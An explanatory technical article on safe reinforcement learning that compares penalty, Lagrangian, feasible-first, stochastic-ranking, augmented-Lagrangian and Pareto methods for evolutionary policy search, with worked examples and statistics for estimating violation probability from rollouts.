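# Evolutionary search for reinforcement learning policies that balance reward against the probability of a safety violation

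## The problem: reward, safety violations and search without gradients

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and training shifts the agent towards behaviour that earned more reward. If the reward counts only arrivals at a target, and a robot arrives sooner by driving over something fragile, training will favour driving over it. Safe reinforcement learning aims to prevent this, usually by subtracting a penalty from the reward each time the agent breaches a safety limit. Someone has to decide how large that penalty should be.

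Another approach, evolutionary search, tries many candidate policies (a policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does) and builds the next batch from those that did best. Since it works from measured results, it could in principle compare candidates on how much reward they collect and how often they break a safety limit, without anyone setting a penalty for each violation. Researchers have tried this with genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and related methods. The value of their results depends mostly on which safety measure the search actually selects on and which numbers a person still has to set by hand.

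### A robot among hazards

A small robot on a flat floor has one motor that turns it and another that drives it forwards or backwards. The floor has a goal circle surrounded by hazards, which are circles that the robot should stay out of. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where everything is and how fast the robot is moving), a set of actions (the motor commands), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward $r_t$ at each time step $t$, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

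The policy here is usually a neural network, whose weights form one long list of numbers $\theta$. One complete run of the policy is a rollout, and the total reward in that run is its return. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average return, $J_r(\pi)$. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number at each step, a safety cost $c_t$, and a limit $d$ on its average total:

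$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

A policy is feasible if it meets the limit $d$. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this constrained formulation should be the field's standard, because what a robot should achieve and what it must avoid are separate specifications. A person still has to choose $d$.

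The robot among hazards comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that the AI company OpenAI released in 2019. It is called Point and is the simplest of three robots. The others are Car, which has two independently driven wheels, and the four-legged Doggo. In the Goal task, the robot earns a small reward for each move towards the goal and a larger one for reaching it, after which the goal moves to a new place. Other tasks involve pressing buttons or pushing a box. Each task has three versions, with no unsafe objects, some or many. The layout changes at random with every rollout, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a route. A rollout lasts 1,000 steps, and each step in which the robot does anything unsafe adds 1 to the cost. All the constrained experiments used a cost limit of 25.

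Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite after support ended for the software connecting it to its physics simulator. They added two more robots, tasks with a speed limit, tasks for several agents and tasks in which the agent works from camera images. They kept the original suite's limit of 25.

### What the limit measures

That limit on expected cost can allow policies that violate safety at very different rates. Suppose each step inside a hazard has a cost of 1, and two policies each run for a hundred rollouts. The first policy enters a hazard for one step in every rollout. The second spends a hundred steps inside a hazard in one rollout and avoids hazards in the other ninety-nine. Both have an expected cost of 1, which is the average over rollouts of the summed cost. But the violation probability, meaning the probability that a rollout contains at least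 one breach, is 100% for the first policy and 1% for the second.

Which policy is safer depends on the hazard. If one touch wrecks the robot, the first policy wrecks it every time. If damage builds up with exposure, as with heat, the single long stay may be the only event that matters. An expected-cost limit cannot distinguish between the two policies. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) criticise the measure for treating rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, and warn that it can lead to riskier behaviour.

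Both measures also ignore how far past the limit the robot goes. Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 per step whether the robot is a centimetre inside a hazard or at its centre. Ray and colleagues measure the size of a violation for a whole policy as $\max(0, J_c - d)$, the amount by which the average cost $J_c$ exceeds the cost limit $d$. A search that selects policies by this amount still does not account for the violation probability.

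There is a one-way link between the measures. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

The violation probability can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, because each rollout with a breach counts once toward the probability and has at least one unsafe step, while a clean rollout adds nothing to either. Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below 0.05 therefore keeps the violation probability at or below 5%. The bound can be very loose. For the second policy above it gives 1, while the true probability is 0.01. A limit of 1 or more doesn't constrain the probability at all. A policy that satisfies Safety Gym's limit of 25 may spend 25 steps in hazards on every rollout, or all 1,000 steps in one rollout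 out of forty. The bound no longer holds if later costs are discounted, because with the common discount factor of 0.99, a first breach at step 500 counts as less than a hundredth of a step.

Most algorithms use expected cost, mainly because it adds up step by step, as reward does, so methods for predicting future reward also work for future cost. The probability of at least one violation does not add up this way. A limit on that probability is called a joint chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues describe the problem with this constraint as quite challenging to solve directly, and note that most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. A designer can avoid the difficulty by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation only, which makes expected cost equal to the violation probability, but the state must then record whether a violation has already happened. The standard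 benchmark tasks assign a cost to every unsafe step.

### The penalty and its weight

The oldest way to handle the cost is to fold it into the reward. The agent maximises

$$\text{return} - w \times \text{cost},$$

where $w$ is the penalty weight. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is simply the better business.

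Both failures arise in an invented example with the robot. Suppose a shortcut through a hazard earns a return of 10 with four unsafe steps, a careful detour earns 7 with 0.1 unsafe steps on average, and standing still earns 0 with no unsafe steps. The shortcut scores highest for any penalty weight below about 0.77, and standing still scores highest above 70. The detour scores highest between those weights, which looks like a comfortable range.

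Training starts with a clumsy policy that earns perhaps 1 and takes 20 unsafe steps. At a weight of 0.77 that policy scores about −14, well below the score for standing still. An agent that improves by small changes can therefore settle on doing nothing, even though the detour would score about 6.9. Nobody knows the figure of 0.77 beforehand, since it depends on behaviour the agent has yet to discover. Ray and colleagues note that, in general, there is no way to work out the right weight from a desired level of safety before running the algorithm. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, while too severe a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything.

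*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports an extreme form of the second failure in agents built on language models. When the agents were trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero on every random seed, a result the paper calls the inaction trap. This is equivalent to setting the penalty weight so high that the reward has no effect, so it doesn't show how large a weight is too large. Li and Shi also achieved high task success with almost no violations using a penalty, once they had restored the reward for the outcome, given credit for compliant actions and added some demonstrations of compliant behaviour. Penalties can therefore work, but they need careful design, most of which is done by hand.

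The usual fix is to let the algorithm adjust the weight. In the car example, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate. These are called Lagrangian methods, after the mathematical technique behind them. Averaged over the 18 Safety Gym tasks with constraints, adding such a weight to PPO, a widely used gradient method, cut the overshoot above the cost limit to 2.6% of plain PPO's, but also cut the return to 24% of plain PPO's.

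Ji and colleagues' results for Point in the first constrained Goal task show how uneven the repair is. TRPO is closely related to PPO, and CPO is a version of TRPO that computes a new penalty coefficient at every update.

| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 26.32 | 48.20 |
| PPO with Lagrangian weight | 12.46 | 37.62 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian weight | 18.99 | 22.87 |
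| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 |

PPO with an adjustable penalty weight lost half its return and still exceeded the safety limit. TRPO met the limit with the same starting weight (0.001) and adjustment speed (0.035). The figures come from ten evaluation runs, so CPO's small overshoot may mean little, but PPO's is harder to dismiss. Ji and colleagues describe Lagrangian methods as sensitive to both the starting weight and the adjustment speed. A high starting weight makes early exploration safer but can prevent the agent from completing the task, while a fast adjustment makes the weight oscillate. The designer no longer has to tune the penalty weight itself, but still has to tune these two settings.

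### Search that needs only a score

All the algorithms in the table improve a policy by following a gradient. They use the individual steps of many rollouts to estimate how a small change in each network weight would alter the result. Black-box search ignores the individual steps and uses only the score for each list of weights. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) describes evolutionary search, a kind of black-box search, as a population of solutions that changes through mutation or crossover (also called recombination) and through selection of the fittest.

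In a genetic algorithm one generation goes like this:

1. Take a population of, say, 100 policies, each a list of network weights.
2. Run every policy for one or more rollouts and record its score, the fitness.
3. Sort the policies by fitness and keep the best 20 as parents.
4. Fill the vacant places with children. Each child is a copy of a parent with a little random noise on its weights, and in some versions it first mixes the weights of two parents.
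5. Carry the best policy over unchanged, so that unlucky mutations cannot lose it, and return to step 2.

For years it was unclear whether a method as crude as evolutionary search could handle large networks. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues (2017) reported that a simple genetic algorithm evolved networks with over four million weights that performed well on Atari games and simulated humanoid walking.

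Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, had made a similar return a few months earlier. The version in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Salimans, Ho and colleagues, keeps a single policy $\theta_t$ and surrounds it with noisy copies. Each generation draws $n$ random vectors $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$ from a standard normal distribution, runs the policy with weights $\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i$ for one rollout each, and records the returns $F_i$. Then it moves the centre:

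$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \, \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i \, \epsilon_i.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how far the copies spread from the centre, and $\alpha$ sets how far the centre moves. The update weights each noise vector by its return, so vectors that led to higher returns move the centre further in their own direction. On average, the sum points in a direction that increases the mean return of the noisy copies, which is a smoothed version of the objective. Salimans and colleagues tried each noise vector together with its negative, and they replaced the raw returns with ranks so that a single outlier could not dominate the update.

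The cross-entropy method falls between the two. It represents its current guess as a distribution with a mean and a spread for each weight, draws perhaps 100 policies from it, and scores them. The mean and spread of the ten best policies' weights then define the next distribution. As the best policies become more alike, the spread shrinks and the search narrows. Implementations often add extra noise to keep this from happening too soon.

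### What one number per rollout buys, and what it costs

These methods need only a score, which can be almost anything computable at the end of a run, including a yes or no. This matters for safety, where the score may be whether the robot entered a hazard. For a fixed starting layout, a tiny change to the weights usually doesn't change that answer but occasionally flips it, so the function has no useful slope. An evolution strategy smooths the function by adding noise to the weights.

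For example, a policy with a single weight might be tried once with noise +1 and once with −1, where a run scores −1 if it enters a hazard and 0 if it doesn't. If only the first run enters a hazard, the sum in the update is −1, and the weight moves down, away from the hazard. If both runs enter a hazard, or neither does, the sum is zero and the update gives no direction. The update improves the average score over the noisy copies, and the policy without noise may enter hazards more or less often than they do.

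Sometimes the only safety information available is whether a violation occurred. Kim and colleagues point to experiments in which a violation destroys the equipment or aborts the trial, so nobody can measure how severe it was.

The simplest policy-gradient method can also work from one number per rollout, but its gradient estimate is noisy. Salimans and colleagues show that the variance of this estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the corresponding term for an evolution strategy does not depend on the number of steps. Their argument assumes that single actions correlate only weakly with the final result and that both methods explore about equally. With 1,000 steps per rollout and a single yes or no at the end, it favours the evolution strategy.

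Genetic algorithms and the cross-entropy method do not even need a score for each policy, only a way to rank the candidates. Any rule that can rank policies will work, and it need not include a penalty weight. Other numbers must still be set by hand, such as the population size, the share of survivors and the amount of noise, but none of them specifies how much reward would offset a violation. Whether the ranking rule implicitly sets such a trade-off depends on how it combines reward with violations.

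The drawback is that the search ignores everything that happened inside the rollout. Salimans and colleagues needed three to ten times as much data to match the final performance of A3C, a gradient method of the time, on most Atari games, and up to ten times as much as TRPO on simulated robots. Savings in computing time partly made up for this. Each update took about a third of the computation, and the method spread so well over many processors that the simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes on 1,440 of them. When rollouts are easy to collect, this speed is worth the extra data.

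Evolutionary search needs more rollouts when it must also measure safety. The gradient methods in the original Safety Gym experiments trained Point and Car for ten million steps, or 10,000 rollouts. A population of 100 policies with ten rollouts each would use that many in ten generations. Even then, a policy that breaks the safety limit in 1% of its runs would show no violations in its ten rollouts about 90% of the time.

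## Turning reward and violation probability into a fitness

Suppose we have run enough rollouts to estimate accurately the average return $R$ and violation probability $p$ of each of six policies. A is fast but risky, C is slower and safer, and E barely moves.

| Policy | Average return $R$ | Violation probability $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.20 |
| B | 80 | 0.05 |
| C | 60 | 0.01 |
| D | 55 | 0.03 |
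| E | 10 | 0 |
| F | 62 | 0.04 |

An evolutionary search selects some of these policies as parents of the next generation, so it needs a fitness that combines reward and violation probability. The five main ways to build one come from constrained optimisation, the study of finding the best solution within given limits. These methods can constrain any measured quantity, so they apply directly to the violation probability.

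### A fixed penalty

The simplest fitness is

$$\text{fitness} = R - w\,p.$$

Since $p$ is the share of rollouts with a breach, the weight $w$ is a fine for each unsafe rollout, in units of return. The six policies score as follows:

| Policy | $w=100$ | $w=200$ | $w=1{,}000$ | $w=6{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **80** | 60 | −100 | −1,100 |
| B | 75 | **70** | 30 | −220 |
| C | 59 | 58 | **50** | 0 |
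| D | 52 | 49 | 25 | −125 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| F | 58 | 54 | 22 | −178 |

If one policy earns more and another is safer, their order flips at the weight

$$w^* = \frac{R_i - R_j}{p_i - p_j}.$$

In *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, Runarsson and Yao (2000) call this the critical penalty coefficient. It is about 133 for A and B, 500 for B and C, and 5,000 for C and E. The six policies are ranked purely by return when the weight is below about 67 and purely by violation probability when it is above 5,000, so changing the weight affects the ranking only between those values. Runarsson and Yao point out that these bounds depend on the problem and can change between generations as the candidates in the population change. A weight that works early in the search may be too small or too large later.

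Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, used a genetic algorithm to design the cheapest welded beam that met five engineering constraints, with 50 runs for each penalty weight. At a weight of 1, 13 runs never found a design that met the constraints, and only three came within 10% of the best known cost. With large weights, all 50 runs found acceptable designs, but most ended more than 50% above the best known cost. The first acceptable design had such an advantage over the rest that its copies took over the population, and the search stopped there.

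Robot policies are also sensitive to the weight. In *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) tried weights from 0.00001 to 100 on five simulated robots and found no value that was good for all of them.

No weight $w$ gives policy F the highest score, even though F is on the Pareto front, which means that no other policy is at least as good on both reward and violation probability and better on one. B earns more than F but violates more often, while C is safer but earns less. F beats C only if $62 - 0.04w > 60 - 0.01w$, which holds for weights below about 67. F beats B only if $62 - 0.04w > 80 - 0.05w$, which holds for weights above 1,800.

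A graph with violation probability on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis shows why. Policies with equal scores lie on a straight line of slope $w$. If we lower such a line from above, the first policy it touches is the winner. At F's violation probability of 0.04, the straight line between C and B is at a return of 75, but F's return is only 62. F is therefore below that line, in a dent in the front, and the descending line always reaches B or C before F.

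The same argument works without a graph. Choosing randomly before each rollout, with a 3/4 chance of running B and a 1/4 chance of running C, gives a violation probability of 0.04, the same as F's, but earns 75. This mixture scores 13 points more than F at every weight. Its score is an average of B's and C's, so at least one of them must beat F by 13 points or more.

Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study a limit on the probability that a whole rollout stays safe. They note that a fixed penalty weight isn't generally guaranteed to reach the solution of the constrained problem. Convex problems, whose fronts have no dents, are an exception. A designer who needs a single policy with at most 4% violations, and who can't randomize between policies, would want F, but no penalty weight would select it.

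### Feasible candidates first

Deb's alternative is to never add return and violation together. His genetic algorithm compares candidates in pairs, using three rules:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective wins.
3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

With a limit $\delta$ on the violation probability, and with return as the objective, the rules correspond to the fitness

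$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } p \le \delta,\\[2pt] R_{\min} - (p-\delta) & \text{if } p > \delta, \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest return of any feasible policy in the population, or zero if there are none. Subtracting the excess from $R_{\min}$ keeps every infeasible policy below every feasible one.

With a limit of 0.02, only C and E are feasible, and C ranks first with a return of 60. The full order is C, E, D, F, B, A. Raising the limit to 0.04 selects F, which no penalty weight could select, and raising it to 0.05 selects B. The limit is now the number set by hand, and it is much easier to justify than a penalty weight because "at most one unsafe run in fifty" describes the robot in terms that an engineer, a customer or a regulator can discuss.

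Deb adds that the method can skip evaluating the objective for infeasible candidates, since nobody would bother to work out the cost of a design that can't be built. This saves no effort for robot policies, because return and violations come from the same rollouts.

The order C, E, D, F, B, A also shows the main weakness of this design. E earns almost nothing, yet it ranks above B and F, which earn six to eight times as much. If the two top-ranked policies become parents, one of them is E, which hardly moves. Early in a search, when the only feasible policies may be ones that do nothing, all the parents could be like E.

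*Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which the search chooses a short sequence of movements rather than a policy. A point on a plane has to reach a goal while staying in a lane, but a forbidden zone blocks the lane, so the point must either leave the lane or cross the zone. A feasible-first version of the cross-entropy method respected both constraints in all 20 runs and never reached the goal. This was strictly the right result, since no route to the goal could satisfy both constraints, but it is unlikely to be what the designer wanted.

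This example also has more than one constraint, which reintroduces weights. Deb rescales the violations of different constraints to a similar size and adds them up, so the rescaling determines how much of one violation is as bad as a given amount of another. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues instead rank the constraints by priority. Their method, TierCEM, filters the candidates by the most important constraint, then by the next, and so on. If a filter would remove every remaining candidate, the method keeps those that come closest to satisfying that constraint.

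TierCEM reached the goal in all 20 runs and broke only the lane constraint when progress towards the goal was ranked first, the forbidden zone second and the lane third. With the last two swapped, it crossed the zone and stayed in the lane. Hand-tuned weights of 0.5 and 0.02 did equally well, but a shared weight of 0.5 led to violations of the more important constraint in all 20 runs under one ordering and in 11 under the other. An order of priority is easier to defend than a pair of weights, but someone still has to choose it. Treating progress as a constraint also means deciding how much progress is enough.

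### Stochastic ranking

Runarsson and Yao wanted infeasible candidates to survive sometimes. Feasible solutions can form separate regions, and a search that discards everything between them may never cross from one to another. For example, a robot policy that clips a hazard while passing it on the left might be a few mutations away from one that takes a good route around the right.

Their method sorts the population like a bubble sort, the elementary sorting procedure that repeatedly swaps neighbours, but with some randomness in the comparisons:

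1. Put the candidates in random order.
2. Go down the list and compare each candidate with the next.
3. If both are feasible, compare them by return.
4. If at least one is infeasible, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the tolerance probability $P_f$, compare the two by return. Otherwise compare them by their penalties, $\phi = \max(0, p-\delta)^2$, where a smaller penalty is better.
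5. Swap the two if they are in the wrong order, and move on to the next pair.
6. Repeat the whole sweep as many times as there are candidates, stopping early if a sweep changes nothing.

A tolerance of 0 gives feasible-first ranking, and with a tolerance of 1, safety has no effect on the ranking. Squaring the excess makes no difference when there is a single constraint, because only the order matters.

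With a tolerance of 0.45 and a limit of 0.02, A beats C when they are compared by return and loses when they are compared by penalty, so A wins 45% of the time. C always beats D, because it earns more and has a smaller penalty, and always beats E, because both are feasible and C earns more. After enough sweeps that the random starting order no longer matters, C comes first in about 65% of rankings, F in 14%, B in 12% and A in 10%. D and E never come first. Unlike feasible-first ranking, the method gives productive but unsafe policies a reasonable chance of becoming parents and does not guarantee second place to the idle policy E.

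Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 mathematical problems, with 30 runs on each. Tolerances just below one half worked best. A tolerance of 0 did worse than 0.45 on six problems and about as well on the rest. Raising the tolerance from 0.45 to 0.475 improved the results on most problems, but on one problem only six of the 30 runs at 0.475 found a feasible solution.

A tolerance of 0.45 is therefore harder to explain than a penalty weight, since it doesn't describe anything about the robot or the task. The case for using it is that roughly the same value worked on many different problems, which isn't true of penalty weights. But those problems had exact objectives and constraints, without rollout noise. Stochastic ranking also still needs the limit $\delta$, so it has one more number to set than feasible-first ranking. The number of sweeps matters too, but Runarsson and Yao fix it because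 changing it has much the same effect as changing the tolerance.

Stochastic ranking can also use constraints other than violation probability. Hu and colleagues applied it to robot policies in an algorithm that also has a gradient-based learner, and ranked the policies by how far each policy's expected cost exceeded its limit.

### An augmented Lagrangian

The fourth design keeps the penalty but changes its weight during the search. In the version of Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis (2026), in *Hybrid Augmented Lagrangian Method for General Constrained Optimization via Evolutionary Algorithms*, an evolutionary algorithm searches for a while with the weights fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the weights and starts the search again. Written for a return and a violation probability, the fitness is

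$$\text{fitness} = R - \lambda\,(p-\delta) - \frac{\rho}{2}\,\max(0,\,p-\delta)^2.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ works like an ordinary penalty weight. The last term is zero for feasible policies and grows with the square of the excess for the others. After each round, the update uses the violation probability of the winning policy:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(p_{\text{best}}-\delta)\bigr).$$

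The multiplier rises when the winner's violation probability is above the limit and falls when it is below. The coefficient $\rho$ sets both the strength of the quadratic penalty and the step size of the multiplier.

For the six policies, $\lambda$ starts at 0, with $\rho = 1{,}000$ and a limit of 0.02. A wins the first round with a fitness of 83.8, but its violation probability is 0.18 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to 180. B wins the second round with 74.15, and $\lambda$ rises by 30 to 210. B keeps winning and $\lambda$ rises by 30 each round until round 13, when $\lambda$ is 510 and C wins by 65.1 to 64.25.

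C's violation probability is 0.01 below the limit, so $\lambda$ now falls by 10 each round. After three wins for C, $\lambda$ is low enough for B to win again, and this cycle of three wins for C and one for B then repeats. The violation probabilities of the four winners average 0.02, so the limit holds on average, but B's is 0.05, and a designer who deploys the last winner may get B.

Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis stop the search once the best solution has stayed feasible and almost unchanged for a set number of rounds. In this example, the search would end at C if two such rounds were enough.

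A larger $\rho$ also solves the problem. When $\rho$ is above about 44,000, the quadratic term is strong enough for C to beat B even if $\lambda$ is zero. If the limit is 0.04, a $\rho$ above 360,000 selects F, because the quadratic term penalises B for exceeding the limit but does not penalise F. An augmented Lagrangian can therefore reach policies that a linear penalty never selects. These thresholds, like the right penalty weight, are unknown before the search.

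Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis therefore adapt $\rho$ as well. They multiply it by a fixed factor when the winner's violation exceeds a small tolerance, and divide it by the same factor otherwise. A person must still set the factor, the tolerance, upper and lower bounds on $\rho$, the starting values and the stopping rule. These numbers are easier to justify than a penalty weight in that the updates can correct a poor starting value, but harder in that none of them has a meaning outside the algorithm.

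Software can hide these settings without removing them. The pycma library for CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of its random noise, includes an augmented Lagrangian that updates the multipliers automatically in every generation. *Elementwise Adaptive Random Search for High-Dimensional Constrained Continuous Global Optimization* (2025) reports testing it with a simplified form of CMA-ES on a problem with thousands of variables. The search improved the objective by 1.2% in about 5,000 evaluations and then stopped improving. One such trial can't show whether the constraint handling or the search was at fault.

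Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, use an augmented Lagrangian to train small robot controllers with an evolution strategy. They put the average size of the violations into the fitness, so the search doesn't select on violation probability. A separate check afterwards selects on it by testing the failure probability.

### Pareto dominance

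The last design leaves the limit out of the search as well. Policy $i$ dominates policy $j$ if

$$R_i \ge R_j \quad\text{and}\quad p_i \le p_j,$$

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. Selection then favours policies that no other policy dominates. In the example, C dominates D because it earns 60 rather than 55 and violates in 1% of rollouts rather than 3%. No policy dominates any of the other five, so A, B, C, E and F all make up the Pareto front, including the F that was out of reach of the fixed penalty.

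*Constraint-handling in genetic algorithms through the use of dominance-based tournament selection* (Coello Coello and Mezura Montes) handles constraints with dominance instead of a penalty function. However, dominance alone often leaves most candidates tied. Here it eliminates only one of the six policies, so the search has little basis for choosing which to breed from. Algorithms such as NSGA-II break ties by favouring policies in sparsely populated parts of the front. This keeps the front well spread, but it also fills much of the population with policies like A and E that nobody would deploy.

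Runarsson and Yao argued that treating the constraint as a second objective makes the problem no easier, since someone still has to balance the two objectives. But the timing of that choice matters to a robot designer. With a penalty, the designer has to choose a weight before knowing what the robot can do. With a Pareto front, the designer can see that moving from C to B adds 20 to the return and makes violations five times as common, then decide whether that is worthwhile. The search needs no limit or weight, and the final decision is easier to defend than either because the designer is choosing between known alternatives.

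### Does selection remove hand-tuning?

Deb, as well as Runarsson and Yao, present their methods as ways to avoid penalty parameters, and in the literal sense they are. One benefit is that the scale of the reward no longer affects the ranking. With a penalty weight, it does. If the designer doubles every reward, the returns in the example become 200, 160, 120 and so on, and any weight between 500 and 1,000 selects B instead of C. At a weight of 800, C scores 52 and B scores 40 before the doubling, while B scores 120 and C scores 112 after it. The designer would have to double the weight to restore the old ranking.

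Feasible-first ranking, stochastic ranking and Pareto dominance compare returns only with other returns, so doubling all the returns does not change their results. The augmented Lagrangian can be partly affected because its multiplier can adapt to the new scale, but its starting values and step size may no longer suit that scale.

The designer still has to choose the limit on violation probability, and a small change can have a large effect. Raising the limit from 0.04 to 0.05 changes the selected policy from F to B and increases the return from 62 to 80. Few designers could explain why they chose one of these limits over the other. The limit also implies an exchange rate between return and violations. Choosing C over B gives up 20 units of return to avoid 0.04 violations per rollout, or 500 units per violation.

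The violation probability also depends on rollout length. If violations in successive rollouts are independent, a policy that violates in 2% of them will violate in about 4% of runs twice as long. Below the limit, reducing the violation probability further does not improve fitness, so a policy with a return of 61 and a violation probability of 0.02 would beat C, despite violating twice as often.

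*Constrained evolutionary optimization*, a later chapter by the inventors of stochastic ranking, shows that using different penalty functions in an evolutionary search amounts to using different selection schemes. Every penalty weight produces a ranking. The reverse is not true for a penalty proportional to $p$, because feasible-first ranking can select a policy that no such weight would, as F shows.

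Defenders of gradient methods have a good reply to all this: they don't tune the penalty weight by hand either. Chen and Paternain update theirs from measured safety. If $V$ is 1 when a rollout contains a violation and 0 when it doesn't, their rule is equivalent to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(V - \delta)\bigr).$$

With a limit of 0.02, an unsafe rollout raises the weight by $0.98\eta$ and a safe one lowers it by $0.02\eta$, so the changes cancel when one rollout in fifty is unsafe. This is the multiplier update of the augmented Lagrangian with a separate step size $\eta$. The designer has to choose the limit, as in an evolutionary search, and also $\eta$ and a starting weight.

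Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, defend a fixed penalty. They use a quadratic penalty in a gradient method and derive from theory how to choose its size. Their proof covers agents that explore as widely as possible in an environment with finitely many states and actions, under convex constraints on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. These constraints can include a limit on expected cost, but they can include a limit on violation probability only if the state records whether a violation has already happened.

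Selection can use the violation probability without a gradient, which is a better argument for it than automatic adjustment of the weight. Chen and Paternain report that gradient estimates for this probability are so noisy that learning suffers in long tasks. They instead reward runs of consecutive safe steps, but this requires choosing the run length. Feasible-first ranking requires only the limit, without a run length or step size.

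However, ranking requires a good estimate of $p$ for every candidate. One lucky result has little effect on a multiplier, which changes gradually over many rollouts, but it can change a candidate's rank, which depends on that candidate's own few rollouts. With ten rollouts each, B would show no violations about 60% of the time, and would then count as feasible and usually beat C.

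## Estimating violation probability from rollouts

Ten rollouts without a violation are weak evidence that a policy is safe. If each rollout independently contains a violation with probability $p$, the probability that $n$ rollouts contain none is $(1-p)^n$. We can rule out every value of $p$ at which a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves

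$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. At 95% confidence, a hundred rollouts without a violation put the violation probability below about 3%, and a thousand put it below about 0.3%. The approximate bound is slightly too high for small $n$. For ten rollouts, it is 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

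A designer usually starts from the other end, with a limit $\delta$ on the violation probability and a chance $\alpha$ of wrongly approving a policy that exceeds it. The number of clean rollouts needed is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\delta)}.$$

For a limit of 1% and a confidence of 99%, the formula gives 458.2, so the policy must complete 459 rollouts without a violation. The 99% means that a policy with a violation probability above 1% would pass less than 1% of the time. The probability that a policy that passed is safe can differ from 99%, because it also depends on how many of the tested policies were unsafe.

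The test also often rejects good policies. A policy that violates in 0.5% of rollouts is well within the limit but fails the test about 90% of the time, and one that violates in 0.1% still fails 37% of the time. Allowing a single violation raises the number of rollouts required to 662 and the second policy's chance of passing from 63% to 86%.

Estimating violation probability from rollouts is the simplest form of statistical model checking, which Picchiami's *On Optimizing Simulation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems via Statistical Model Checking* describes as running randomly chosen scenarios until the desired statistical guarantees hold. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds an evolution strategy around a check of this kind. The check ends either with scenarios in which the policy failed or with a guarantee, at the chosen confidence, that the failure probability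 is below the chosen limit. The guarantee applies only to the scenarios the check draws from, so it may not hold on a real floor with less grip than the simulated one.

Bounding a small probability takes far fewer rollouts than estimating it. Estimating a violation probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value, at 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 rollouts. Picchiami studied this kind of estimation on a model of the Apollo lunar module's autopilot, where each simulation took about 7 seconds. At that speed, 459 rollouts take 55 minutes on one machine and 38,000 take about three days. That study estimated an expected value, the average error in the module's orientation, to within as little as 0.1% of its value. Two stopping rules, both known to need close to the minimum number of samples, differed by up to 31 million simulations.

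### Selection favours lucky policies

These bounds hold for a policy chosen before its rollouts, but evolutionary search picks the policies with the best rollout results. Suppose a generation has 1,000 candidates, each with a true violation probability of 0.05, and each candidate gets 20 rollouts. On average, $1{,}000 \times 0.95^{20} \approx 358$ of them show no violation, so their measured violation probability is zero even though the true value is 0.05. Even if the true probability were 0.20, about 12 candidates would show no violation.

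For one candidate, 20 rollouts without a violation are enough to rule out a violation probability of 0.20 at 95% confidence, because a policy with that probability would produce such a record only 1.2% of the time. But if a search evaluates 1,000 policies with that probability, about 12 of them will show no violations in 20 rollouts.

Ranking by return can make this worse, since risky policies often earn more. Suppose a population contains 100 copies of policy A from the earlier example, which has a return of 100 and a violation probability of 0.20, and every other policy earns less. With feasible-first ranking and a limit of 0.02, a policy counts as feasible after 20 rollouts only if it had no violations. There is a 69% chance that at least one copy of A had none and therefore ranks first, with an estimated violation probability of 0 even though its true probability is 0.20.

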